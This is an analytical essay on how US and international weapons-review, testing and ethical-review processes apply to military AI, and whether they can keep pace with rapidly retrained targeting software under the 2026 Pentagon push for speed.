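# Whether legal and ethical review can keep pace with military AI

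## How armed forces review new weapons, and where AI enters

Under international law, states are expected to check a new weapon before their soldiers use it. A military lawyer decides whether the law allows the weapon at all, testers find out whether it works as its makers claim, and some defence ministries also compare it with their own principles for artificial intelligence (AI). States developed these procedures for shells, missiles and aircraft, which change slowly once production begins. AI software changes faster. Engineers can retrain a target-recognition model, send the new version to the front and retrain it again the following week. Governments that fear falling behind their rivals have reason to hurry the engineers.

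In *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, US Army officers Colonel Andrew McKee and Lieutenant Colonel Christina Colclough describe a scenario imagined at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, an autonomous weapon's sensors fail to recognise them as targets, and engineers update the software. McKee and Colclough expect that armies will sometimes need to make such updates in hours. This raises the questions of who checks the new version, against what standard, and whether they check it before or after the weapon uses it to fire.

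### Article 36 and the states that follow it

The main legal rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. It is part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and which US documents call the law of war or the law of armed conflict. Unlike most of that law, Article 36 also applies in peacetime. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". If the law forbids every use, the state may not field the weapon. If it forbids only some uses, the reviewer sets conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, suggests limiting an AI system to defence, keeping it in stable and predictable surroundings, or requiring direct human control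 throughout.

Some states that negotiated the protocol wanted an international body to judge new weapons, as Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Few states supported the idea, and each state now reviews its own weapons. A state can assign the review to a standing committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser. States keep most reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough they were.

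The protocol does not define its key terms, so lawyers have had to. In the definitions Buchan adopts, a weapon is an instrument for acts of violence against the enemy. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is the way a force uses either of them, such as bombing from high altitude or sending drones in swarms. An old weapon also counts as "new" if it is modified enough to invalidate the earlier review. Buchan's examples are software that guards a state's own computer networks, which needs another review if programmers alter it to pursue intruders into the attackers' networks, and an AI-enabled drone, which does not need one if engineers make it lighter to save fuel.

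Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counts 174 parties to the protocol and 22 states outside it, including the United States, Israel, India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey. The United States and Israel review their weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 has become customary law, which binds states through their consistent practice. Israel calls weapons reviews the best way for a state to keep to lawful means, but does not call them a duty.

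The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the duty to review new weapons also comes from the Geneva Conventions, whose parties all promised to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. In the committee's view, a state cannot keep that promise without reviewing new weapons. Buchan partly agrees. He reads the promise as requiring a state to review a weapon before fielding it, but only against humanitarian law. Article 36 is broader because it applies while a state is still studying a weapon and covers every rule of international law that binds that state.

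Few states are publicly known to review new weapons. Jevglevskaja found at least twenty with a review process and names twenty, of which eighteen are parties to the protocol, or about one party in ten. Buchan gives a figure of "fewer than 20", but takes it from a 2019 article. The evidence behind the count is uneven. Jevglevskaja interviewed the reviewing authorities of Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, and *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes nine national procedures based on officials' answers to a questionnaire. For Russia, Italy and Finland, she relies solely on their delegates' claims at diplomatic meetings. Other states may rely on reviews by their allies or suppliers, or may not disclose their own. Still, the question of whether review can keep pace with AI hardly arises for most of the world's armed forces, because there is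 no public sign that they review weapons.

### The American process, step by step

American legal review of weapons dates back at least to the First World War, when the office of the US Army's Judge Advocate General, its most senior lawyer, advised that newly designed armour-piercing ammunition was lawful. The Department of Defense (2017), answering the questionnaire that Boulanin and Verbruggen used, wrote that the United States has no single, formal mechanism for review. The department (the Pentagon from here on; the Trump administration calls it the Department of War) issues directives that require reviews, and each service carries them out in its own way.

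Directive 2311.01, on the Pentagon's law of war programme, requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Directive 5000.01, on buying weapons, adds that purchases must comply with US law, treaties and customary law, and that an authorised attorney must conduct the review. Both took their current form in 2020, and the Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* still listed those versions in August 2026. The department said in 2017 that the Judge Advocates General of the Army, Navy and Air Force were responsible for the reviews, and that the Air Force extended them to cyber capabilities. Pentagon policy did not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare, though a lawyer reviewing a weapon would often consider any new method that came with it.

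The lawyer works from three questions in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which McKee and Colclough set out in their post for the Lieber Institute:

1. Did the makers design the weapon to cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injury beyond what a military purpose needs?
2. Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate, so that no user could direct it at military targets and spare civilians?
3. Does it fall into a category that the law prohibits outright, as it does biological and chemical weapons?

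Even when a weapon clears all three, the lawyer still studies how commanders plan to use it and may recommend restrictions, extra training or rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force).

An update to a targeting model will hardly ever change the answer to the first or last of these questions, because new software does not change what a warhead does to a body and cannot turn it into a chemical weapon. But an update can change how well the weapon tells military targets from civilian ones. If a retrained model mistakes buses for tanks often enough, a lawyer has to ask again whether the weapon is indiscriminate, and can only answer from test results.

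For autonomous weapons the Pentagon adds a step called the senior review, under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). This is Directive 3000.09, for which an update is on order. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the weapon needs a second approval, and there the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. The officials must satisfy themselves that:

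- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- the weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator;
- testers have tried it under realistic conditions, with an enemy who fights back;
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

They also need a preliminary legal review at the first approval and a complete one at the second. The senior review is therefore in addition to the ordinary weapons review.

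Many weapons never come before these officials. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, from their review. It also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects rather than people, and weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

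It is uncertain whether any weapon has gone through the senior review. The directive was first issued in 2012, and in 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet needed the review. The outlet pointed out that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers. In January 2023 an official would not tell a civil society briefing whether any system had been through the process, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Because there are no known cases, there is little evidence about how quickly the review works or whether it can stop a weapon.

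Army Regulation 27-53 requires lawyers in the Army's National Security Law Division to review every weapon before it is fielded, according to McKee and Colclough, writing for the Lieber Institute. If soldiers later modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion lapses and the division must write a new one.

These rules do not give a clear answer for the tanks with tyres. The retrained weapon is still used to destroy tanks, and if the update works it has the same effects, so under the Army's test the old legal opinion may well still apply. But Directive 3000.09 could require another senior review, because its list of changes that can call for one includes algorithms and expected enemy countermeasures, and both have changed here. The difference must be substantial enough to put the weapon outside the earlier approval,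 and the directive does not define how large a difference that is. McKee and Colclough regard the matter as open and want the Army to decide at what point retraining a lawful system on new enemy tactics requires a new review.

A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 gives lawyers ten days to review weapons for use against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The ten days start when the lawyers have the information they need, so they exclude the time testers spend producing it. The figure is provisional, because on 10 November Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a revised text of what appears to be the same memo.

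### Four checks that go by the name of review

In arguments about military AI, "review" can mean any of four checks, which differ in who carries them out, when they happen, and what they can prevent. The table describes how they work in the United States.

| Check | Who does it | When | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | An authorised military lawyer | Before purchase or fielding, and again after a material change | The fielding of an unlawful weapon, or particular uses of a lawful one |
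| Test and evaluation | Military testers and engineers, often with the manufacturer's data | During development, before fielding and after later changes | The fielding of a system that does not perform as claimed |
| Ethical review | Programme staff and AI officials | From design through use | Little by itself, except where the senior review applies |
| Legal advice on an attack | The commander's legal adviser | While the commander plans and carries out the attack | A particular strike, if the commander takes the advice |

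A weapons review covers the weapon in its normal or expected use and does not settle whether a given strike is lawful. A guided bomb passes easily, but a pilot can still drop it on a hospital. Legal advisers who work beside commanders assess individual strikes. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make such advisers available, and the United States, though not a party to the protocol, has not objected to that article. An adviser considers whether the target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and what precautions the attackers can take, but the commander makes the decision.

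The lawyer relies on facts from test and evaluation, and Buchan gives several reasons why AI makes those facts harder to trust. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network (the kind of model behind most current AI) behaves as it does, so a good record in trials may be "more luck than judgement". The training data may leave out conditions that the system will meet in the field. A system that keeps learning after the trials may behave in ways that no tester saw. An enemy can also deceive the software, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport.

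Testing is also the check most likely to cover a weekly update. Under its directive on autonomy, the Department of Defense requires testers to examine changes engineers make after the first operational trials and confirm that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. This applies even when a change is too small to need a new legal opinion. So under the present rules, testers would most likely retest the retrained tank-finder, whether or not lawyers reviewed it again.

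Ethical review has the least force of the four. The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in 2020, and they go beyond what the law demands:

- *Responsible*: people exercise judgment and remain answerable for the system.
- *Equitable*: staff take steps to reduce unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the people involved understand how the system works and can audit it.
- *Reliable*: the system has defined uses, and testing covers those uses over its whole life.
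- *Governable*: people can switch the system off when it misbehaves.

Officials in the senior review must confirm that autonomous weapons are consistent with these principles. Practice is looser for other military AI. A 2021 memo added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, and in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how far ten AI projects followed the tenets. Most had taken "at least initial steps", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four of the ten officials surveyed said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The audit covered ten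 of more than 300 projects, too few to show how common such gaps are. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, described the tenets as a memo that the department has signalled people should follow, not a formal instruction.

Goussac and Liivoja argue in a post for the Lieber Institute that a finding of unlawfulness should overrule any advice in favour of using a system. If the review finds the system lawful, the decision-maker may still reject it on technical, ethical or policy grounds.

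### Weapons that choose, software that advises

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon can meet this definition even if a supervisor is able to stop it. It does not meet the definition if an operator selects the specific targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank. Buchan gives Israel's Iron Dome as an example of an autonomous weapon system. It detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds, predicts which will hit populated areas, works out when falling debris would do least harm, and makes the final decision to intercept. If the United States used such a system to defend a base, with an operator supervising, the system would not need the senior review.

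A decision-support system gives people recommendations, which they may accept or reject. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an imagined case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. Analysts ask the software to find targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the software proposes a new plan using aircraft already nearby, and warns that their bomb has a larger blast. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. The software never fires anything, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover it. Whether a weapons review must cover it is disputed.

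The process in that example depends heavily on the people at the end of it, and more so when a military shortens or skips earlier review. One error they can make is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the software marks a bus as a troop carrier and the analyst approves the strike. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert, as when the software fails to flag a school beside the target and nobody looks. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an analyst who has seen one bad recommendation discards the next ten good ones. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect automation bias to be worst when the pace is fast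 and the software combines several steps of analysis into a single recommendation. They present this as a risk and report no measurement of it.

### Four views on whether review can keep up

Advocates of faster fielding argue that delay endangers soldiers, and that armed forces should shorten reviews or hand them to lawyers nearer the front. Critics of the present system say it is too slow for software that changes weekly and leaves out some of the most important software, especially decision-support systems. Supporters of continuous review want lawyers and testers to keep examining a system for as long as it is in service, instead of reviewing it only once before fielding. A fourth group doubts that competing armed forces will restrain themselves under any procedure of their own, and wants outside limits, such as a treaty.

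## The case for faster fielding and shorter review

The most powerful advocate of faster fielding is Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary. In an AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he told commanders and senior officials that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". It was one of three memos on AI, data and innovation dated that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for military contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

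Hegseth's central claim is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean how closely a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Hegseth does not define the word or estimate either risk. But he and other advocates of speed argue that delay also kills people, that rivals will not wait, and that systems improve through use.

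### Why advocates want speed

Over-cautious reviewers can cause deaths that nobody traces back to them. If testers approve a faulty drone jammer and a drone gets through, investigators will ask who approved it. But if the testers spend six months testing a jammer that works, and a drone hits a barracks in the meantime, few people will think to blame them. Hegseth wants officials to count the losses that come from waiting. In a speech on 12 January, he said that barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez's Pentagon news report, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

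Drones over American bases are the advocates' most concrete example. Breaking Defense (2026) reported 230 drone incursions over US military installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in the year after. Lieutenant Colonel Adam Scher, a spokesman for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against drones, said the task force would not put up with "a slow-moving bureaucracy" while the threat moved fast (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). However, the figures count sightings and do not show how many of the drones were hostile, or that a slow approval let any of them through.

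Advocates also argue that faster fielding would protect civilians. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump wrote that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". Several targeting experts also hope it can, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. Software could, for example, check a proposed target against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. If such software works, delaying it leads to civilian deaths as well as soldiers' deaths. But testers need time to find out whether it works, so this is a weak reason to shorten testing.

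Hegseth wrote in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* that adversaries together build millions of unmanned systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them at scale. Trump added in his June memo that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". On this view, a careful country that falls behind leaves the advantage to less careful ones, so its caution does not make war more humane. Whether rivalry demands this speed is disputed. The production figures do little to settle the question, since a country's drone output depends at least as much on its factories and budgets as on its legal review.

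It is harder to dismiss the argument that some faults appear only in the field, where the army that corrects them first has the advantage. Hegseth wants the armed forces to put AI in operators' hands, gather feedback "within days not years" and send out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". One of the seven projects in his January memo, Open Arsenal, aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours. The imagined case of the tanks with tyres shows why this appeals to soldiers. Testers had no particular reason to try the software on such tanks before the enemy put tyres on them, and another six months of trials might not have revealed the fault.

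But this is an argument for quick retesting as much as for less testing. It also depends on somebody noticing the failures. Soldiers will soon learn that their weapon fails to detect tanks with tyres on them, because those tanks will keep advancing. But if the weapon misidentifies a bus behind enemy lines as a tank and destroys it, they may never find out unless somebody inspects the wreck. An armed force that relies on feedback from combat will therefore tend to correct the faults that make it lose battles before the faults that kill civilians.

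### What the January memo changes

Hegseth wants the newest commercial AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Testers have at most a month with each model unless the company gives them early access. He also orders monthly reports on how quickly the leading projects deploy their systems, and says future funding will depend mainly on measures of use and "mission impact". In the memo, he does not ask for a measure of errors or harm to civilians.

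The memo creates a "Barrier Removal Board" under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The board meets monthly, has "authority to waive non-statutory requirements", and can refer obstacles to the deputy secretary. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, contracting, hiring, and authorisations to operate (the security approvals software needs before it runs on military networks). He does not list weapons reviews, but he ends with "other policies" that slow experimentation and fielding, which could include them.

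In the memo, Hegseth also gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A company that accepts such a contract cannot use its terms of service to forbid lawful military uses. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, have since agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon because it insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

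A reasonable argument for such contracts is that elected governments, unlike software companies, answer to voters for how they fight. But the contracts also give the Pentagon's own lawyers more responsibility. If a supplier can no longer object to a lawful use, somebody in government has to decide which uses are lawful, and Hegseth wants government to decide faster.

Finally, the memo redefines "responsible AI", under a heading that replaces "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Hegseth bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and tells the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the memo. In his speech three days later, he said that the days of "equitable AI" were gone and that responsible AI would now mean AI that is objectively truthful, secure and used within the law.

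Hegseth's definition leaves out much of the Pentagon's 2020 list of principles. He plainly rejects equity, at least as his predecessors understood it. The definition also does not say that AI should be traceable, reliable and governable. He did not revoke these principles outright, and they still apply in the senior review of autonomous weapons. Trump's June memo then restored part of the list in other words. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also keeps commanders accountable, but has no clear counterpart to traceability.

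### What "non-statutory" can reach

In the United States, most of the checks called review are Pentagon policy rather than statutory requirements, which Congress writes into law.

| Check | Main basis in the United States | Could the Pentagon waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | Directives 2311.01 and 5000.01, and service rules such as Army Regulation 27-53 | Probably, if review is only policy, as the United States holds |
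| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Yes; the Deputy Secretary already can in cases of urgent military need |
| Test and evaluation | Statute for operational tests of major programmes, policy for much of the rest | Only where it rests on policy |
| Ethical review | The 2020 principles and a 2021 memo | Yes |
| Legal advice on an attack | Mainly Pentagon policy, consistent with Article 82 of Additional Protocol I | Perhaps, but it comes after fielding and does not delay it |

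Congress has legislated mainly on testing. Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, bars a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed its initial operational tests. But a programme counts as major largely because of its cost, and a retrained target-recognition model will rarely cost enough by itself, so the statute protects the testing of a new fighter jet much better than the testing of a weekly update to the jet's software. For security approvals, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to protect their information systems, but much of the procedure for authorising software is set by policy rather than law.

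No waiver can make an unlawful weapon lawful. The bans on indiscriminate weapons and on unnecessary suffering bind the United States whether or not a lawyer has reviewed a weapon. Although treaties are not statutes, a Pentagon board cannot release the country from them. A waiver could, however, let soldiers carry a weapon that no lawyer has examined. If the International Committee of the Red Cross is right that the Geneva Conventions require states to review new weapons, skipping the review would itself break a treaty.

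It is less clear how far the board's power extends inside the Pentagon. Directive 3000.09 lets the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review, but Hegseth's memo gives a broader power to a board under Michael, who is one of the senior reviewers. If the board can waive the senior review, Michael oversees a body that can cancel a review he takes part in. The board is not publicly known to have waived a weapons review or a senior review.

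Trump's June memo probably narrows what the board can do. It requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" for AI across the national security agencies. This requirement is also non-statutory, but it comes from the president, and a board three levels below him can hardly set it aside. The memo sets no minimum, though, so the board could still approve very little testing.

### Ten days for the lawyers

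Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 shows in more detail what shorter review could look like, though it covers only counter-drone systems, not military AI in general. If an Air Force base wants an interceptor that the Army already uses, the officials who decide must draw on the Army's existing approvals and test results. The Air Force may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. The services must also share their completed legal reviews.

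If the base does need a new legal review, the ten-day limit generally applies, according to a Pentagon release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. ExecutiveGov reported that systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. When tests show low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals so the base can use the interceptor while they complete the paperwork.

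Every obstacle must have a named owner and a deadline. An official who refuses a request has to sign an explanation and send it to Task Force 401. If an official has not acted after 30 days, the base notifies Hegseth's office.

Much of this is sensible. An interceptor is no more dangerous when the Air Force buys it from the Army's supplier, and a second identical safety review would add little. Standard tests make reused reviews more trustworthy. In March 2026 the task force adopted common criteria for testing counter-drone technology so that different organisations could produce comparable data, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The September memo also does not change the rules on when troops may use these systems, or authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety.

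Ten days may be enough to review a radio jammer, which injures nobody directly and raises few questions under the law of war. An interceptor that picks its own targets is harder to review, because the lawyers need to know how often its software mistakes a light aircraft or a bird for a drone. They can in principle wait for that information, since the ten days begin only once they have the "necessary information". But a commander under threat and a lawyer with doubts may disagree about what information is necessary, and officials have to record delay as a risk.

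AI also makes it harder to reuse earlier approvals. A missile built to last year's design is the same missile, but a retrained target-recognition model might count as a new configuration or as the same one with no material change. If every retrained version counts as new, the rule against repeat safety reviews saves little time, but if none does, a version that behaves quite differently could go into use on an old approval.

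On 5 November Hegseth issued a corrected copy, under which officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It also removes the role of a deputy general counsel, a senior Pentagon lawyer assigned to the office that manages unmanned systems. Under the earlier text, that lawyer was to help coordinate reviews before fielding and keep legal support consistent. Under the new text, the services send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, Vincent reported. Pentagon spokespersons did not immediately explain the change.

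The lawyer who now passes the reviews to the general counsel works for the organisation whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use quickly. The memo also gives officials more reason to approve than to refuse, because a refusal requires a signed explanation and a report to the task force. Neither fact shows that lawyers will approve unlawful weapons, and the change in routing may be a small administrative correction, since the reviews still reach the general counsel.

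Faster fielding is easiest to justify for counter-drone systems. Their targets are usually machines, the threat to a base can be immediate, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts many supervised defensive systems from the senior review. If the software wrongly fires on a harmless drone, the owner loses a drone, although falling debris or an error near civil aircraft could do far more harm. Errors in decision-support software can be more serious, because wrongly marking a house as a headquarters can lead to a strike that kills a family. The counter-drone memo gives no argument for shortening review of decision-support software, so advocates would need a separate one.

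### Autonomy and targeting policy since April

Trump's June memo replaced a Biden-era memo on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. That is a fair summary of the memo's tone, but the text calls for both speed and oversight. Trump orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and also asks for standard methods of testing AI within 120 days. He tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could be a real safeguard for software that suppliers update every few weeks, because reviewers cannot examine changes they do not know about.

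The memo also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires yearly reviews of it after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a version newer than the 2023 text.

Outside experts disagree about what the update should do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the current definitions over replacing them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes extending them to software that commands weapons or directs a force. That would bring more systems under the directive when Hegseth wants fewer obstacles.

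In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of the armed forces' doctrine on choosing targets, replacing one from September 2024. It did not announce the revision, but Bloomberg reported the contents in June. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

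The doctrine warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines, though it does not provide them, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. But the warning is hard to reconcile with the doctrine's ambition for AI, because if AI starts actions that people are too slow to start, a person monitoring those actions may also be too slow to stop a bad one.

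Pentagon officials deny that they have reached that point. One told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The chapter is about the future, so it does not contradict his statement. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years of work, so the chapter cannot be due only to Hegseth's January memo.

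On 30 September Hegseth also launched Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027. The command is still a proposal. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need legislation. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own component of the command.

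The command's planners, Owen West and Max Strasiser, take the argument from use further than Hegseth's January memo did. In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut". They also promised that nobody would declare the new systems "ready on paper". This could make the test stricter, since a system that performed badly in an exercise would lose its funding however good it looked on paper. But combat can reveal a weapon's faults only once it is in use, and a weapons review and the trials behind it are supposed to catch the worst faults before then.

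A rival plan in the Senate would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. The people who want a weapon in service would then work in the same organisation as the people who judge whether it is ready. That could speed up corrections, because testers and users would talk every day, but it could also make testers less willing to say that a weapon isn't ready.

### Whether speed has to cost oversight

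One objection from procurement law is that the January memo assumes the Pentagon can gain speed only by giving up control. Hegseth calls testing, security approvals and contracting procedures "blockers" and sets up a board to waive them. Projects can then negotiate their way out of requirements that every project once had to meet.

The same objection applies to contracts. Under "any lawful use" terms, the government takes over risks that suppliers used to manage through their own restrictions. The memo also makes "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI but gives contracting officers no method for judging it.

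The objection is most convincing here, because the quality of a waiver depends on the judgment of the person who grants it. Officials now have the power to drop requirements, but retirements, buyouts and job cuts have thinned the Pentagon's acquisition workforce, leaving them with fewer colleagues who could tell them which requirements matter. The office that oversees responsible AI was also short-staffed, with most of its posts empty in February 2026, a month after Hegseth's memo, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

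Advocates can reply that faster approval need not reduce accountability, because much delay comes from duplicated work and unanswered requests. Leaving an approval in a queue for three months protects nobody during that time. Joint Interagency Task Force 401 writes in *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (2026) that "speed and accountability can coexist". The task force is judging its own work, but the Pentagon's software rules offer some support for the claim.

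In September 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued an instruction on writing and maintaining software. Its stated aims include "aligning governance with delivery speed", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, and it connects operational evaluations to the automated pipelines that build and release new versions. A programmer who changes the code can then trigger many of the tests immediately instead of waiting months for a separate trial.

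Davies did not exempt AI from these checks. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and significant datasets they used. These rules cover how programmers write software, not whether a targeting model can tell a tank from a bus. But they show that the Pentagon can ask for faster delivery and more checking in the same document.

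The reply is more convincing for Davies's instruction and the counter-drone memo than for the January memo. In January, Hegseth did not distinguish between a duplicate approval and the only test a system would ever get. He left that judgment to the Barrier Removal Board, and there is no known public list of what it has waived.

Waivers may not be the quickest way to remove delay either. On 27 October Michael, who oversees the board, asked an advisory board to study how the Pentagon could adopt commercial AI on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. One of the advisory board's tasks is to find out whether different parts of the department could share a single security authorisation. In January, Hegseth had called for faster sharing of those authorisations.

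## The case that current review is too slow and misses key software

Hegseth and critics of the present system agree that review is slow. But the critics, many of them military lawyers and legal scholars, want checks that work on software rather than fewer checks.

Critics of current review argue that reviewers cannot examine software as fast as engineers change it, and that some of the software that most affects who gets attacked is never reviewed. These claims rest on different evidence, and an army could solve either problem and still have the other. If it doubled its legal staff but its rules covered only weapons, nobody would review its targeting software. Extending the rules to that software without hiring more lawyers would give each lawyer more to review.

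### The tanks with tyres

The lawyers and technical experts at the May 2025 symposium used the disguised-tank scenario to discuss pace. Once engineers have updated the software to recognise tanks with tyres, the enemy can try a different disguise. In their Lieber Institute post, McKee and Colclough compare this with Ukraine, where an innovation by one side soon provokes another from its opponent. An army in that position would have to update its software repeatedly, sometimes within hours.

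If the update needs a new legal opinion, the lawyer serving with the unit cannot write it. The National Security Law Division conducts the Army's weapons reviews, although the Judge Advocate General may assign particular systems to other offices. McKee and Colclough call this central process "a single point of failure". If the division has more work than it can handle, every modified weapon that needs an opinion has to wait, no matter how many lawyers are serving with the units.

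McKee is the senior lawyer of US Army Europe-Africa, so he knows the system from the inside. But he and Colclough do not say how many reviews the division completes or how long they take, and they cite no update that reached soldiers late because of a lawyer. They write that the present system has served the force "exceedingly well to date", but predict that the Army would fall behind if it had to fight with autonomous weapons at the pace of the war in Ukraine. The prediction is plausible, but outsiders can't check it against the Army's record because the reviews are mostly secret.

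The Army also has a reason to keep reviews in one place, because few people can do them well. Buchan says a reviewer may need to know human rights and environmental law as well as the law of war, and must understand test results well enough to question them. He doubts that a commander and a legal adviser in the field would always have that knowledge, or be able to reach the engineers who do. Anyone who wants to move reviews nearer the front, as McKee and Colclough do, has to answer this objection.

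### Backlog and delay

A review office can be slow because its queue keeps growing or because each review takes too long even when there is no queue, and the two problems have different remedies.

In an example with invented numbers, engineers send six software changes a week to an office of ten reviewers. Each change takes one reviewer two weeks, so the office can finish five reviews a week and the backlog grows by one. After a year, 52 changes are waiting, which is more than ten weeks' work even if the engineers send nothing new. Two more reviewers would stop the backlog from growing, and three more would slowly shrink it.

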